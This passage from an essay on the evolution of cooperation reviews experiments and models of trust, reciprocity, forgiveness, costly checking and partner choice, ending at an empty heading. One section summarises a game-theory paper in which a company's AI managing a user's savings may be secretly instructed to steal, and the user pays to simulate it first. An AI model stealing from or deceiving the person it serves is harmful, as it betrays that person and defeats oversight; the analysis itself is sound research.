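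Participants therefore avoided checking even where avoiding it earned them no trust. This suggests that people follow a general rule against appearing to calculate, rather than working out what observers will think in each case. Such a rule would fit the view that people pick up feelings about looking instead of solving the game. But if people follow such a rule, the fact that they don't check doesn't show that anyone would have punished them for checking.

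Engeler and Raihani suggest that punishment is harder to interpret than helping. Someone who helps a victim has few possible motives besides kindness and wanting to look good. Someone who takes money from a cheat may want fairness but may also be spiteful, so a punisher who doesn't ask about the cost might be devoted to justice or eager to hurt someone. Observers may also have felt that another player in an online game had no right to punish anyone.

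The results for people who declined to punish support this explanation. Those who declined without checking the cost returned 42.5% of what they received, and those who checked first returned 38.5%. Punishing might have been free, so people who declined without checking were probably reluctant to harm the cheat even if it cost them nothing. Those who checked first may have declined because they wanted to save money. The meaning of not checking therefore depends on the decision that follows. It was a good sign in people who helped or refused to punish and, if anything, a bad sign in people who refused to help.

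### Asking about the effect on others

In the envelope game, partners have no reason to mind when someone asks how a decision will affect other people. Engeler and Raihani's last two experiments let participants check this effect before deciding. Participants were told that acting would cost 5p, but the effect on the recipient was uncertain, somewhere between 1p and 30p.

The results give little support to the idea that observers mind when helpers ask how much good their help would do. Observers sent 63.1% of their money to helpers who hadn't asked and 61.5% to those who had, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the difference was only slightly larger when helpers could check the cost to themselves, so the experiments don't show that observers treat the two kinds of question differently.

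Potential helpers seem to have been somewhat wary of being seen to check how much good their help would do. In private, 83% checked, compared with 78% when observed. The difference was no longer statistically significant among those who understood the game well.

In a study of punishment, Engeler and Raihani expected people to check more often when observed, because a responsible person should want to know how much harm a punishment will do. Being observed made no clear difference over the whole sample, but among participants who understood the game well, it reduced checking from 75% to 64%. Observers sent slightly more to punishers who had checked, though in the main test this difference could have been due to chance. Some people may therefore avoid checking in public even when it would help them treat others fairly.

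### Quick decisions

Outside the laboratory, observers are more likely to notice how quickly someone answers than to see them decline to open an envelope. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) asked people to judge characters who had found a wallet full of cash and decided, quickly or after long thought, whether to return it. Deciding quickly made readers think better of those who returned the wallet and worse of those who kept it, because a fast decision suggested to them that the person had felt no conflict.

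This matches the pattern in what helpers and non-helpers returned in the trust game. It also suggests why agreeing quickly can earn trust even when the person knows the cost. A colleague who sees that the paper has 300 pages and still agrees at once has looked at the cost but doesn't appear torn. The envelope game doesn't distinguish between looking and being torn, because opening the envelope is the only thing player 2 can object to.

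The evidence that people decide faster to impress others is thinner. It includes Jordan and colleagues' experiment on helping and one by Engeler and Raihani, who timed decisions about whether to punish. Participants took about 8.2 seconds when observers would learn whether they had been fast or slow, and about 8.9 seconds when observers wouldn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the Bayes factor was only 2.2, below the level that Engeler and Raihani count as even weak evidence. Observers didn't trust fast punishers more than slow ones, and fast punishers didn't return more.

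Researchers also dispute whether deciding quickly makes people more cooperative. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, asked groups of four to contribute to a common pool that benefited everyone. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds. This supported the social heuristics hypothesis that people cooperate intuitively.

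Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 21 laboratories that repeated the experiment. When they included everyone, people under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is essentially no effect. When they left out people who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had, those under pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more. But about two thirds of the people under time pressure did not answer in time. Leaving them out means comparing an unusually quick third of one group with nearly all of the other, and people who answer quickly may differ in other ways. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with this kind of bias and with time pressure having no causal effect.

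This result is a problem for the claim that intuition makes people generous, but much less so for the claim that speed is a useful sign of generosity. A quick yes is informative if generous people answer faster when nobody rushes them. But if speed doesn't cause generosity, demanding an immediate answer gains nothing, and it removes the difference in speed that might have shown who was willing.

### How well each prediction holds up

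The best-supported prediction is that people check less when others can see them. Engeler and Raihani found this clearly for checking the cost of helping and the cost of punishing, although most people still checked. It is less certain that people also check less often how their choice affects others, and the evidence on decision speed is weak.

Observers probably trust people who help without checking the cost slightly more, at least if the observers understand the situation. But this result depends on how the data are analysed, and it doesn't extend to people who punish without checking. The studies of quick decisions support the broader idea that people trust those who feel no conflict about doing the right thing, but feeling no conflict is different from not knowing the cost.

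The large Prolific experiment gives good evidence that helpers who don't check the cost are somewhat more trustworthy, though Capraro and Kuilder's conclusion suggests that this may not hold in every setting. The difference is too small for an observer to judge helpers only by whether they checked, and it was measured as generosity in a second game where everyone knows what they could keep. None of these experiments tests whether people who look abandon their partners when the temptation becomes large, so that part of the envelope game still rests on theory.

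## Cooperating whatever the partner does: why it is unstable, and how much a population can carry

A friend who keeps no count of favours may go on helping someone who never helps in return. This risk differs from that of a colleague who never asks how long a paper is, and so may miss a chance to gain by refusing. The donation game isolates the friend's risk because it has no unknown temptation.

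### A population of unconditional cooperators

Suppose everyone in a large population cooperates whatever their partners do, and partners meet at random. With *B* = 3, *k* = 1 and *w* = 0.8, as before, each person earns 10 from a relationship and a lone defector earns 15.

Defectors keep this lead as they multiply. If a share *x* of the population still cooperates, a cooperator earns 15*x* − 5 on average and a defector earns 15*x*. The difference is always 5, the cost of helping for five rounds, or *k*/(1 − *w*) in general. Long relationships make reciprocity work, but here they increase the defector's lead. At *w* = 0.98 a relationship lasts fifty rounds on average, and the lead is 50. Because cooperators never withdraw help, the prospect of more rounds gives a defector no reason to change.

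The physicist Alexandre Morozov describes such a collapse in Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). In his example, a player who cooperates loses 10 and the partner gains 20. If each individual is equally cooperative towards everyone, a simulated population ends up defecting within about 500 generations. Morozov and Alexander Feigel found that cooperation can survive if individuals are able to treat partners from some groups better than others. The individuals have to recognise whom they are dealing with, but they don't necessarily need a record of past favours.

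### How drift lets defectors in

Reciprocators can keep defectors out, but neutral drift can make unconditional cooperators more common among them. Defectors can profit once unconditional cooperators exceed a certain share of the population, which is 58% in the running example.

In a group of 100, that means 59 people. While there are no defectors, the number of unconditional cooperators is as likely to go up by one as down by one, so a single newcomer's strategy has a one in 59 chance of reaching 59 people before it dies out. This is unlikely on any one occasion, but it will eventually happen if people keep trying unconditional cooperation from time to time.

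The problem also arises when people rely on reputation instead of their own dealings with a partner. Sigmund and Brandt study both kinds of reciprocity in *Der Gute, der Böse und der Diskriminator* and find that unconditional cooperators can invade a population of conditional cooperators, but defectors cannot.

### How many people can ignore their partners' conduct

The figure of 58% comes from comparing a defector with an unconditional cooperator. The defector saves the cost of helping in every round, whoever the partner is, which is worth 1 × 5 = 5 over a relationship. But the defector loses the help that each reciprocator would have given after the first round, which is worth 3 × 4 = 12 over an average of four such rounds. If a share *r* of the population are reciprocators, defecting brings no advantage as long as 12*r* ≥ 5, or *r* ≥ 42%.

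In symbols, the saving is *k*/(1 − *w*) and the average loss is *rBw*/(1 − *w*), so defectors stay out only if

*r* ≥ *k*/(*Bw*).

The remaining share, up to 1 − *k*/(*Bw*), can ignore what their partners do. The table gives this share for other benefits and lengths of relationship, with the cost of helping still at 1.

| Benefit to the partner | 2 rounds on average (*w* = 0.5) | 5 rounds (*w* = 0.8) | 20 rounds (*w* = 0.95) |
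|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 2 | 0% | 38% | 47% |
| *B* = 3 | 33% | 58% | 65% |
| *B* = 10 | 80% | 88% | 89% |

When helping gives the recipient far more than it takes from the helper, a group can include many people who never keep track of what their partners do. When helping takes half as much as it gives, more than half the group must keep track, however long relationships last. In both cases, the people who don't keep track rely on those who do, much as tolerant partners in the envelope game rely on watchers.

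A population that drifts past the limit doesn't necessarily collapse. Over a relationship with a defector, a reciprocator loses 1 and an unconditional cooperator loses 5, so the arrival of defectors gives reciprocators an advantage over unconditional cooperators. Under the replicator dynamics, if *d* is the share of defectors, the share of reciprocators changes at the rate

d*r*/d*t* = *rd*(8*r* − 1).

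The share of reciprocators therefore grows whenever it is above 12.5%, however the rest of the population is divided between defectors and unconditional cooperators. Suppose drift has reduced reciprocators to 30% when the first few defectors arrive. Defectors then spread to about 12% of the population before they die out, leaving 59% reciprocators. If drift had reduced reciprocators to 20%, defectors would reach about half the population before dying out. If reciprocators start below 12.5%, defectors take over completely. In a small group, chance may also eliminate the last reciprocators while defectors are common.

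### How much one person can forgive

The same limit applies to a player who overlooks some of a partner's defections. Such a player starts by cooperating, always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability *q* after the partner defects. At *q* = 0 this strategy is tit for tat, and at *q* = 1 it is unconditional cooperation. Theorists call the strategies in between *generous tit for tat*.

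A partner who defects against this player saves 1 now but lowers the chance of receiving help in the next round from certainty to *q*. There is an 80% chance that a next round will take place, and help is worth 3, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 3 × (1 − *q*). The partner has no reason to defect if *k* ≤ *wB*(1 − *q*), which gives

*q* ≤ 1 − *k*/(*Bw*).

This is again 58%. The generous player remembers only the last move, so the partner faces the same choice in every round and can't do better with a more elaborate pattern of defections. At *q* = 0.5, an unconditional defector expects 3 in the first round and 1.5 in each of four more, for a total of 9, less than the 10 from cooperating. At *q* = 0.7, the total is 11.4, so the generous player will be exploited.

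The two limits are the same because a defector gets as much from a population in which 58% of people always forgive as from one in which everyone forgives 58% of the time. But the losses are shared differently. In the mixed population, each unconditional cooperator who meets a defector loses 5, and each reciprocator loses 1. When everyone is equally generous, each person who meets a defector loses about 3.3.

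Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study how much people can forgive if they remember more than the last round. Their games have no end, so someone who remembers one round can cooperate after a defection with a probability of at most 1 − *k*/*B*, or 67% in the example. Other players count a partner's defections over the last *n* rounds. To avoid exploitation, they must lower their probability of cooperating by at least *k*/(*nB*) for each defection they remember. Someone who remembers three rounds can cooperate with a probability of up to 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 6/9 after three. A single defection may therefore go almost unpunished at first, because the player remembers it, and may retaliate, for three rounds.

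But a player who reliably forgives one lapse at a time is open to exploitation. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting will never provoke it. With the example's payoffs, that partner earns an average of 2.5 per round instead of the 2 from steady cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues also ran evolutionary simulations, in which longer memory led to more cooperation when players could respond to the order of a partner's moves, but not when they could only count defections.

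The room for forgiveness depends on the ratio of benefit to cost, so it can shrink when people do each other bigger favours. In simulations in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014), players began with *B* = 3 and *k* = 1, but could evolve more valuable and costlier help. Each increase of 1 in the cost raised the benefit by 1.25. At a cost of 7, the benefit would be 10.5, and mutual cooperation would yield 3.5 per round instead of 2. But the most a player could safely forgive, if relationships never ended, would have fallen from 67% to 33%. At first, players who cooperated with each other gained by increasing both the benefit and the cost, but then defection took over. When the benefit could rise without the cost, cooperation remained stable.

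### What mistakes change

Cooperators have a reason to forgive one another only if they sometimes defect by accident. If one of two reciprocators forgets a favour, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in return, and they keep alternating. Each then earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2. Two generous players would recover sooner. At *q* = 0.5, a feud ends after an average of one retaliation if neither makes another mistake.

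But mistakes also help unconditional cooperators spread faster. Someone who retaliates against a generous player saves 1 and loses 2.4(1 − *q*) in expected help, which is more than 1 as long as *q* is below the limit. Retaliation therefore loses more than it saves against exactly those generous players who are safe from exploitation. Unconditional cooperators never retaliate, so they earn slightly more than these generous players. Selection then helps them spread, whereas without mistakes they could spread among generous players only by luck.

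Reciprocators can avoid this if they treat deserved retaliation differently from an unprovoked defection. Under one modified version of tit for tat, a player who has defected by mistake accepts the partner's retaliation and then goes back to cooperating. The partner can therefore retaliate without starting a feud, and its payoff is 1 higher than an unconditional cooperator's would be. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) proves that a modified tit for tat can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of a mistake.

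That result doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the proof covers unconditional defection too. Accepting retaliation also requires both players to agree who was at fault. If Ann doesn't realise she let Bob down, his retaliation will look to her like an unprovoked defection, and the feud will begin anyway.

### Cycles of defection, reciprocity and unconditional cooperation

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, study the long-run behavior of a finite population with only three strategies: unconditional defection, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation. They assume that players of any type occasionally mutate into any other, and that reciprocating slightly lowers a player's payoff. This gives unconditional cooperators a slight advantage over reciprocators, so they can spread by selection as well as by drift.

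The population cycles as reciprocators replace defectors, unconditional cooperators replace reciprocators, and defectors replace unconditional cooperators. Imhof and colleagues found that it can spend almost all its time on tit for tat, even though unconditional defection is the only one of the three strategies that does strictly better against itself than any alternative would.

This is possible because the steps of the cycle take different amounts of time. Suppose 100 people play the running example and copy one another by the rule that Hilbe and colleagues used, with a selection strength of 0.1. Suppose also that reciprocating has no cost, and that new strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. A new reciprocator then has a 2% chance of taking over a population of defectors, and a new unconditional cooperator has a 1% chance of taking over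 a population of reciprocators. A new defector has a 40% chance of taking over a population of unconditional cooperators. In the long run, the population consists of reciprocators about two thirds of the time and defectors about one third. It consists of unconditional cooperators less than 2% of the time, but that is long enough for defectors to return.

These proportions are sensitive to the assumptions. If the strength of selection were 1 instead of 0.1, a lone reciprocator among defectors would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of taking over, because the first few reciprocators earn less than the defectors around them. The cycle would be the same, but defectors would hold the population 99% of the time.

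The choice of strategies matters too. García and Traulsen point out in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012) that two of the three strategies are cooperative, so a population that changed at random would cooperate two thirds of the time. They added five more strategies to cover every combination of first move, response to cooperation and response to defection. Tit for tat still did best over a wide range of conditions when any strategy could mutate into any other.

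It did much worse when only one of the three instructions could change at a time. To become a reciprocator, a defector must change two instructions, the first move and the response to cooperation. A reciprocator becomes an unconditional cooperator by changing only the response to defection. If people tend to adjust their habits a little at a time, they may therefore find it easier to stop keeping track of their partners than to start reciprocating. The model doesn't show which kind of change is more realistic, and the answer could well differ between inherited behaviour and copied habits.

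### Why no strategy is safe from every sequence of invaders

Replacing tit for tat with a better strategy wouldn't end the cycles. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no strategy without randomization is evolutionarily stable in that game. Their result contradicted the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had made tit for tat famous through his computer tournaments and had argued that reciprocity, once established, would resist invasion.

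When an equilibrium fails the test for evolutionary stability, a strategy that drifts in can give another strategy an advantage. García and van Veelen (2016) prove in *In and out of equilibrium I* that this can happen to any equilibrium if the relationship is likely enough to continue. For example, unconditional cooperation can drift into a population playing tit for tat and then give defection an advantage.

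Cooperation can also return to a population of defectors. Players who defect in the first round and then copy their partners earn the same 0 as the defectors around them, so they can become more common by drift. Suppose a newcomer cooperates for the first two rounds and then copies its partner. Against an unconditional defector, it loses 1.8 on average. Against a player who defects first and then copies, it loses 1 in the first round but gains 2 in each later one, for an average total of 7. The newcomer therefore earns more than 0, and can spread, once about one in five players defects first and then copies.

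In 2018, García and van Veelen checked whether populations follow such paths. They represented strategies as small machines that could become more complicated without limit, and simulated populations of 512 and 1,024. The payoffs were those of the running example with 1 added to each, and *w* was 0.75. Cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. They conclude that cleverer players would not escape the cycles, and that how people come up with new strategies probably matters more for how much they cooperate.

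Proofs of this kind show that a path exists, but not how long a population will take to find it. A cooperative equilibrium that lasts for a thousand generations may be stable enough for most purposes. The proofs also assume that players make no mistakes. A more demanding test allows for mistakes and measures how large a share of invaders a strategy can repel, even if they are a mixture of types. By this standard, *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) finds that unforgiving strategies do badly, including unconditional defection and "grim", which cooperates until the partner defects once and never cooperates again. As relationships become longer and mistakes rarer, there is no fixed share of invaders, however small, that these strategies can always repel.

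### Whether some cheating helps cooperation last

Reciprocity has a weakness, which is that people gain nothing by keeping track of their partners when everyone cooperates. Jiborn (2007), in *Partial Compliance*, argues that a community may therefore need a few defectors. Jiborn defends the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's suggestion that strict moral standards, a "Sunday school morality", can improve people's behaviour even though people will often fall short of them.

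Jiborn first considers a population of reciprocators in which a few people are always experimenting with defection. The experimenters do badly and soon stop, but others replace them. In the running example, if 5% of the population were defecting at any given time, reciprocators would earn an average of 0.2 more than unconditional cooperators over a relationship, so unconditional cooperation would have to spread against selection.

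Jiborn leaves the question of where this would settle to future simulations. For the running example, the replicator dynamics give an answer if everyone occasionally switches at random to one of the other two strategies. However rare these switches are, the population can settle at about 34% unconditional cooperators and 66% reciprocators, with very few defectors. That share of unconditional cooperators is well below the 58% limit. Without the defectors, random switching between the two cooperative strategies would leave half the population in each. The result assumes that the population is large enough for chance not to matter and that reciprocity has no payoff penalty of its own.

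Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, also find that frequent experimentation can help cooperation. It keeps defectors from forming a uniform population that is hard to change, and it produces mixtures of cooperators that are harder to exploit than cooperators of a single type.

In Jiborn's other case, people meet only once but have reputations. One person can help the other at some loss to themselves, and anyone caught refusing to help an innocent person counts as guilty. Conditional cooperators help only the innocent. If every refusal became known, nobody would refuse, nobody would be guilty, and people who ignored reputations would do as well as those who checked them. But suppose a refusal has a 90% chance of becoming known in four meetings out of five, and a 10% chance in the rest.

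Suppose again that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. An innocent person can expect help in 80% of meetings, so a good reputation is worth 2.4 at the next meeting. Refusing in a visible meeting saves 1 but loses 2.16 on average, so people help. Refusing in a hidden meeting also saves 1 but loses only 0.24 on average, so they refuse. One meeting in five is hidden, and one in ten of the refusals there becomes known, which leaves about 2% of people with a guilty reputation. Anyone who checks reputations saves 1 by not helping them. Unconditional cooperation therefore now earns less than conditional cooperation and can't spread by drift.

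Jiborn concludes that partial compliance may be the best a community can hope for. The rule must still forbid cheating in hidden meetings, even though nearly everyone does it. If the community excused hidden refusals, there would again be no guilty people and no reason to check. Making every meeting visible would have the same effect. Jiborn calls partial compliance with this rule "organized hypocrisy", a phrase borrowed from the political scientist Stephen Krasner.

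The argument shows that people stay vigilant only if there is something to detect, but this need not be deliberate cheating. Honest mistakes can also keep them vigilant, as the modified tit for tat shows, and so can newcomers who haven't yet learned the local rules. A community that already has enough of either gains nothing from hypocrisy. The benefit of checking is also very small in the example. Checking avoids a loss of 1 in about one meeting out of fifty, so people will keep doing it only if looking up a reputation lowers their payoff by less than 0.02 each time.

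## Conditions under which ignoring partners' actions can last

When people ignore their partners' conduct, defectors do better than cooperators because they receive as much help and give none. Cooperation can last only if cooperators receive more help than defectors. In the donation game, where a helper gives up *k* to provide a partner with *B*, the share of rounds in which cooperators receive help must exceed the defectors' share by at least *k*/*B*. With *B* = 3 and *k* = 1, if defectors receive help in half their rounds, cooperators must receive it in at least five-sixths of theirs.

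Reciprocators create this difference by observing their partners and withdrawing help from those who defect. But the difference can also arise in other ways, some of which let a person cooperate without knowing anything about their current partner.

### Cooperators who mostly meet cooperators

One way is assortment, which means that people of the same type meet more often than they would by chance. Suppose that with probability *r* a person's partner uses the same strategy, and that otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. If a share *x* of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest always defect, a cooperator receives help with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x* and a defector with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. The difference is *r*, however many cooperators there are. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn more than defectors if

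*rB* > *k*.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived for help between relatives. For relatives, *r* is genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. With *B* = 3 and *k* = 1, *r* must exceed 1/3, so indiscriminate generosity can spread among full siblings. It can spread among half-siblings only if the benefit is more than four times the cost.

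The length of the relationship makes no difference here, because extra rounds increase the gains and losses in the same proportion. Unconditional cooperators may replace reciprocators through neutral drift, but defectors still cannot spread, because they do worse even among people who never retaliate.

Nobody has to recognise a relative or remember a favour for this to work. It may be enough that people live near their relatives, or that neighbours copy each other's habits. But the protection disappears if people start to mix more widely. If *r* is 0.5 in a village and villagers start having 40% of their meetings with random outsiders, *r* falls to 0.3 and defectors can spread. The rule also assumes that people don't compete mainly with those they help. If a valley can feed only a fixed number of families, helping a neighbour's family grow may leave less room for another cooperator's family.

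A smaller amount of assortment can still help if relationships last. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) found that when partners met at random, populations went through the usual cycles of cooperation and defection but spent substantially more time on defection. A little assortment was enough to produce high levels of cooperation, but it did so through conditional strategies.

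In the running example, a rare reciprocator in a population of defectors earns 10 from another reciprocator and loses only 1 to a defector, so it does better than the defectors if *r* is more than 1/11. A rare unconditional cooperator loses 5 to each defector and needs an *r* of more than 1/3. When *r* is between these two values, assortment can get reciprocity started but can't by itself protect people who ignore their partners' conduct. It does allow a community to include more of them, because the share of reciprocators needed to keep defectors out falls from 42% without assortment to 32% when *r* is 0.1, and to 6% when *r* is 0.3.

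### When observing a partner takes effort

If checking what a partner did lowers a player's payoff by *m* per round, unconditional cooperators spread among reciprocators by selection as well as by drift, as in the cycles that Imhof and colleagues studied. In the running example, unconditional cooperators earn 10 while reciprocators earn 10 − 5*m*.

A population in which nobody checks can't last either, and under the replicator dynamics with *m* = 0.1, neither can a mix of all three strategies. The strategies earn the same when about 42% of people are reciprocators, 46% are unconditional cooperators and 12% are defectors, but any small disturbance to this balance grows into wider and wider swings until defectors take over.

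Lasting mixtures are possible in other games. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) studies a game in which a truster decides whether to deal with a trustee. If the truster declines, both get a modest payoff. If the truster accepts and the trustee cooperates, both get a larger one. If the trustee defects, it gets 1 and the truster gets nothing. Each trustee inherits a probability of cooperating, which can be anything from zero to one. Trusters can accept everyone, reject everyone, or give up some payoff to see a few of the trustee's past decisions and accept only if enough of them were cooperative.

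When nobody could see past decisions, the most common type of trustee never cooperated, and there was little trust. When trusters could see two past decisions, some payoffs led to a stable mixture of people who accepted everyone, people who rejected everyone and people who checked. Most of those who checked accepted only trustees who had cooperated both times. The trustees also split into two groups, one that never cooperated and one that usually did. Trusters who accept everyone help the first group, since a defector earns more from them, and trusters who check help the second.

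The split among trustees in turn makes checking worthwhile, because the value of checking depends on how much partners differ and not only on how well they behave on average. In McNamara and colleagues' example of this mixture, a truster gets 0.56 by declining and 0.77 from a cooperative trustee, and checking reduces the payoff by 0.04. If every trustee cooperates 73% of the time, accepting and declining both yield about 0.56, while checking yields 0.52 because it reveals nothing useful. If instead 73% of trustees always cooperate and the others never do, the average is the same, but two past decisions are enough to tell them apart, and checking yields 0.67.

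Some people in this population trust blindly for as long as the mixture lasts, because others check often enough to keep many trustees cooperative. Under other conditions, McNamara and colleagues found cycles instead of a steady mixture. Trustworthy partners encouraged blind trust, blind trust encouraged cheating, and cheating led people to reject everyone until trustworthiness recovered. Cycles and split populations both became more common as trusters could see more past decisions.

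### Checking less as trust grows

A player can check a partner's actions at first and check less often later. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) model this in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* with a strategy that starts as tit for tat, checking the partner in every round. Once the partner has cooperated often enough, the player keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, the player permanently returns to tit for tat.

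In the standard case, a relationship lasts 50 rounds, mutual cooperation yields 1 per round, and each check reduces the checker's payoff by 0.25. A reciprocator who checks every round earns 37.5 with another reciprocator. Two players who check for three rounds and then in one round out of four earn about 46.3 each, avoiding most of the loss from checking every round.

Han and colleagues also include a strategy that exploits this trust by cooperating until the partner relaxes and then always defecting. It has about four rounds before the partner notices, and earns about 10 in total, compared with the 46.3 it could have earned by continuing to cooperate. With these payoffs, the trusting player could check as rarely as one round in 28 before betrayal became profitable, so very little checking is enough to deter a partner who would lose a long relationship by defecting.

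Relaxed checking still doesn't make the strategy stable. An unconditional cooperator among players who check this way never checks and earns 50. The advantage of ignoring partners completely has shrunk from 12.5 to 3.7, but that is still enough for unconditional cooperators to spread, and defectors can then invade.

In simulated populations of 100, Han and colleagues found that the most common strategy was to trust but check occasionally, as long as each check reduced a player's payoff by no more than about 0.3. When checks reduced it by much more, unconditional defectors were most common. In relationships of 20 rounds, defectors did best when the stakes were so low that cooperation hardly made up for the effort of checking. When the stakes were extremely high, players who built up trust in order to betray it did best, because a single betrayal brought them a large gain. Trust survived over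 a wider range of stakes in longer relationships.

Trust could also reduce cooperation. When checking was easy but trusting players rarely did it, they attracted players who specialised in betrayal. Without the trusting players, ordinary reciprocators would have been careful enough to keep cooperation going.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* extends this model to games in which exploitation is less attractive. It defines trust as checking a partner less often, whether or not this leads to more cooperation. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, it covers the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, each hunter does best to join the hunt if the other does, but risks going hungry if the other doesn't.

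Players who trusted but sometimes checked were common in all three games. Unconditional cooperators were also common in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, but almost absent from the prisoner's dilemma. People can therefore ignore their partners' actions entirely when there is little to gain by exploiting a cooperator, or when cooperating is worthwhile even with someone who defects. Otherwise, they need to check at least occasionally. Cutting checks from 25% of rounds to 4% made trust more useful for cooperation in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, but less useful in the prisoner's dilemma.

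Checking less also prevents some of the feuds that mistakes start between reciprocators, because a player who rarely checks misses most mistakes and keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, allowing trust raised cooperation most when players made mistakes in about 2–3% of rounds. However, a player in this model who catches a mistake never trusts that partner again, which is harsher than most friends would be. Neither paper lets evolution change how soon players relax or how often they check, so the simulations don't show that populations would evolve a sensible amount of checking.

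There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* cites an experiment with repeated trust games in which participants checked on their partners less often when they had to pay to do so, and less often in later rounds.

### Paying to simulate an AI partner

People may be able to check some partners in advance. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, consider AI partners, whose behaviour someone with access to their code could predict by running it. In their example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If Bobble has told it to steal, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice declines, neither gains anything.

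If Alice can't check what Bobble, an AI, will do, she walks away, because Bobble would gain by stealing. Suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate Bobble, which can't tell a simulation from the real thing. Always simulating is not an equilibrium, because Bobble would then never steal and Alice would be wasting $7,000. But if she trusted Bobble without ever simulating it, it would steal.

In one equilibrium, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6, while Bobble steals with probability 7%. Bobble can expect $25,000 from honesty and the same from theft, which succeeds one time in six. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her an average loss of the same amount. On average she gains $16,250, which is better than walking away. In another equilibrium, Bobble is likely to steal and Alice walks away without simulating.

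If simulation became cheaper, Bobble would steal less often, but Alice would trust Bobble without checking only as often as before, because how often she must check depends on what Bobble would gain by stealing. If simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would steal only 1% of the time. If it cost more than $20,000, Alice would gain nothing by using it and would walk away.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation benefits both players in a broad class of trust games. But when a partner will cooperate only if they can keep something private, the mere possibility of simulation can leave both players worse off.

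### Choosing a partner and staying free to leave

Many friends choose each other with some care and then stop keeping count of favors. If both can still leave, the threat of leaving may replace retaliation. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either player can end the partnership after any round. Both players then immediately get new partners who know nothing about their past.

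This freedom also helps cheats. If everyone cooperated from the first round, a player who defected and left after every round would get 3 each time, while the others got 2. So there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the start. But there are equilibria with a probation period. Both players defect in the first round and cooperate from the second round on, and either leaves if the other defects after the first round.

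In the running example, one round of probation is enough. Players who follow this rule earn nothing in the first round of a partnership and 2 in every later round, for an average of 1.6 per round. A player who always defects earns nothing in the first round and 3 in the second, if the partnership lasts that long, and must then start again with someone new, for an average of 1.33. Defectors earn less because they change partners more often and so go through the unrewarding first round more often.

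Although the option to leave rules out immediate cooperation, Graser and colleagues found that it raised cooperation overall, by 42% on average across many simulated benefits and relationship lengths. One reason is that populations of defectors broke up sooner, and another is that leaving creates assortment. Cooperators stay with each other and leave defectors, who then mostly find other defectors among the players without partners. Graser and colleagues measure assortment by how much more likely cooperators are than defectors to have a cooperator as a partner. This is the *r* in Hamilton's rule, but here it comes from players' choices instead of kinship.

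Ignoring partners' actions can last only if enough other players still notice defections and leave. Players who complete the probation round and then cooperate unconditionally can become more common by neutral drift. In the running example, defectors gain an advantage once such players exceed about 11% of the population. If the other players punished defection by defecting forever instead of leaving, the limit would be 58%. Leaving is a weaker deterrent at first because the defector can immediately find another partner, whereas a partner who stays and retaliates keeps the defector from moving on.

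Defectors find it harder to take over completely when people leave partners who defect. As defectors multiply, they meet each other more often, and people who stay with a defector do worse than people who leave. Graser and colleagues found that populations of leavers therefore lasted longer than populations of retaliators, provided that new strategies appeared fairly often.

People can stay ready to leave a partner without keeping track of favors. It may be enough to notice eventually that a friend never helps. How attentive people need to be depends on how quickly a cheat can find a new partner. In the running example, with one round of probation and instant replacement, each player must notice at least 62.5% of defections. If everyone needed five rounds to find a new partner, noticing 21% would be enough.

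A delay between partners can also make probation unnecessary. If finding a new partner took one round, a player who cooperated from the start would earn 10 in every six rounds on average, or 1.67 per round. A player who defected and left would earn 3 in every two rounds, or 1.5 per round. The conclusion that cooperation can't begin immediately therefore depends on cheats finding new partners very quickly. Close friends take much longer to replace, which may be one reason they can pay so little attention to each other's record.

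Partner choice supports cooperation even more strongly if people know something about a newcomer's past. In simulations in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015), individuals who could choose partners by reputation cooperated about 96% of the time. This rate hardly changed when the same individuals met so rarely that almost nobody had a chance to return a favour directly. They helped others who would probably never repay them, and received help from different individuals in return.

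### Letting other people keep track

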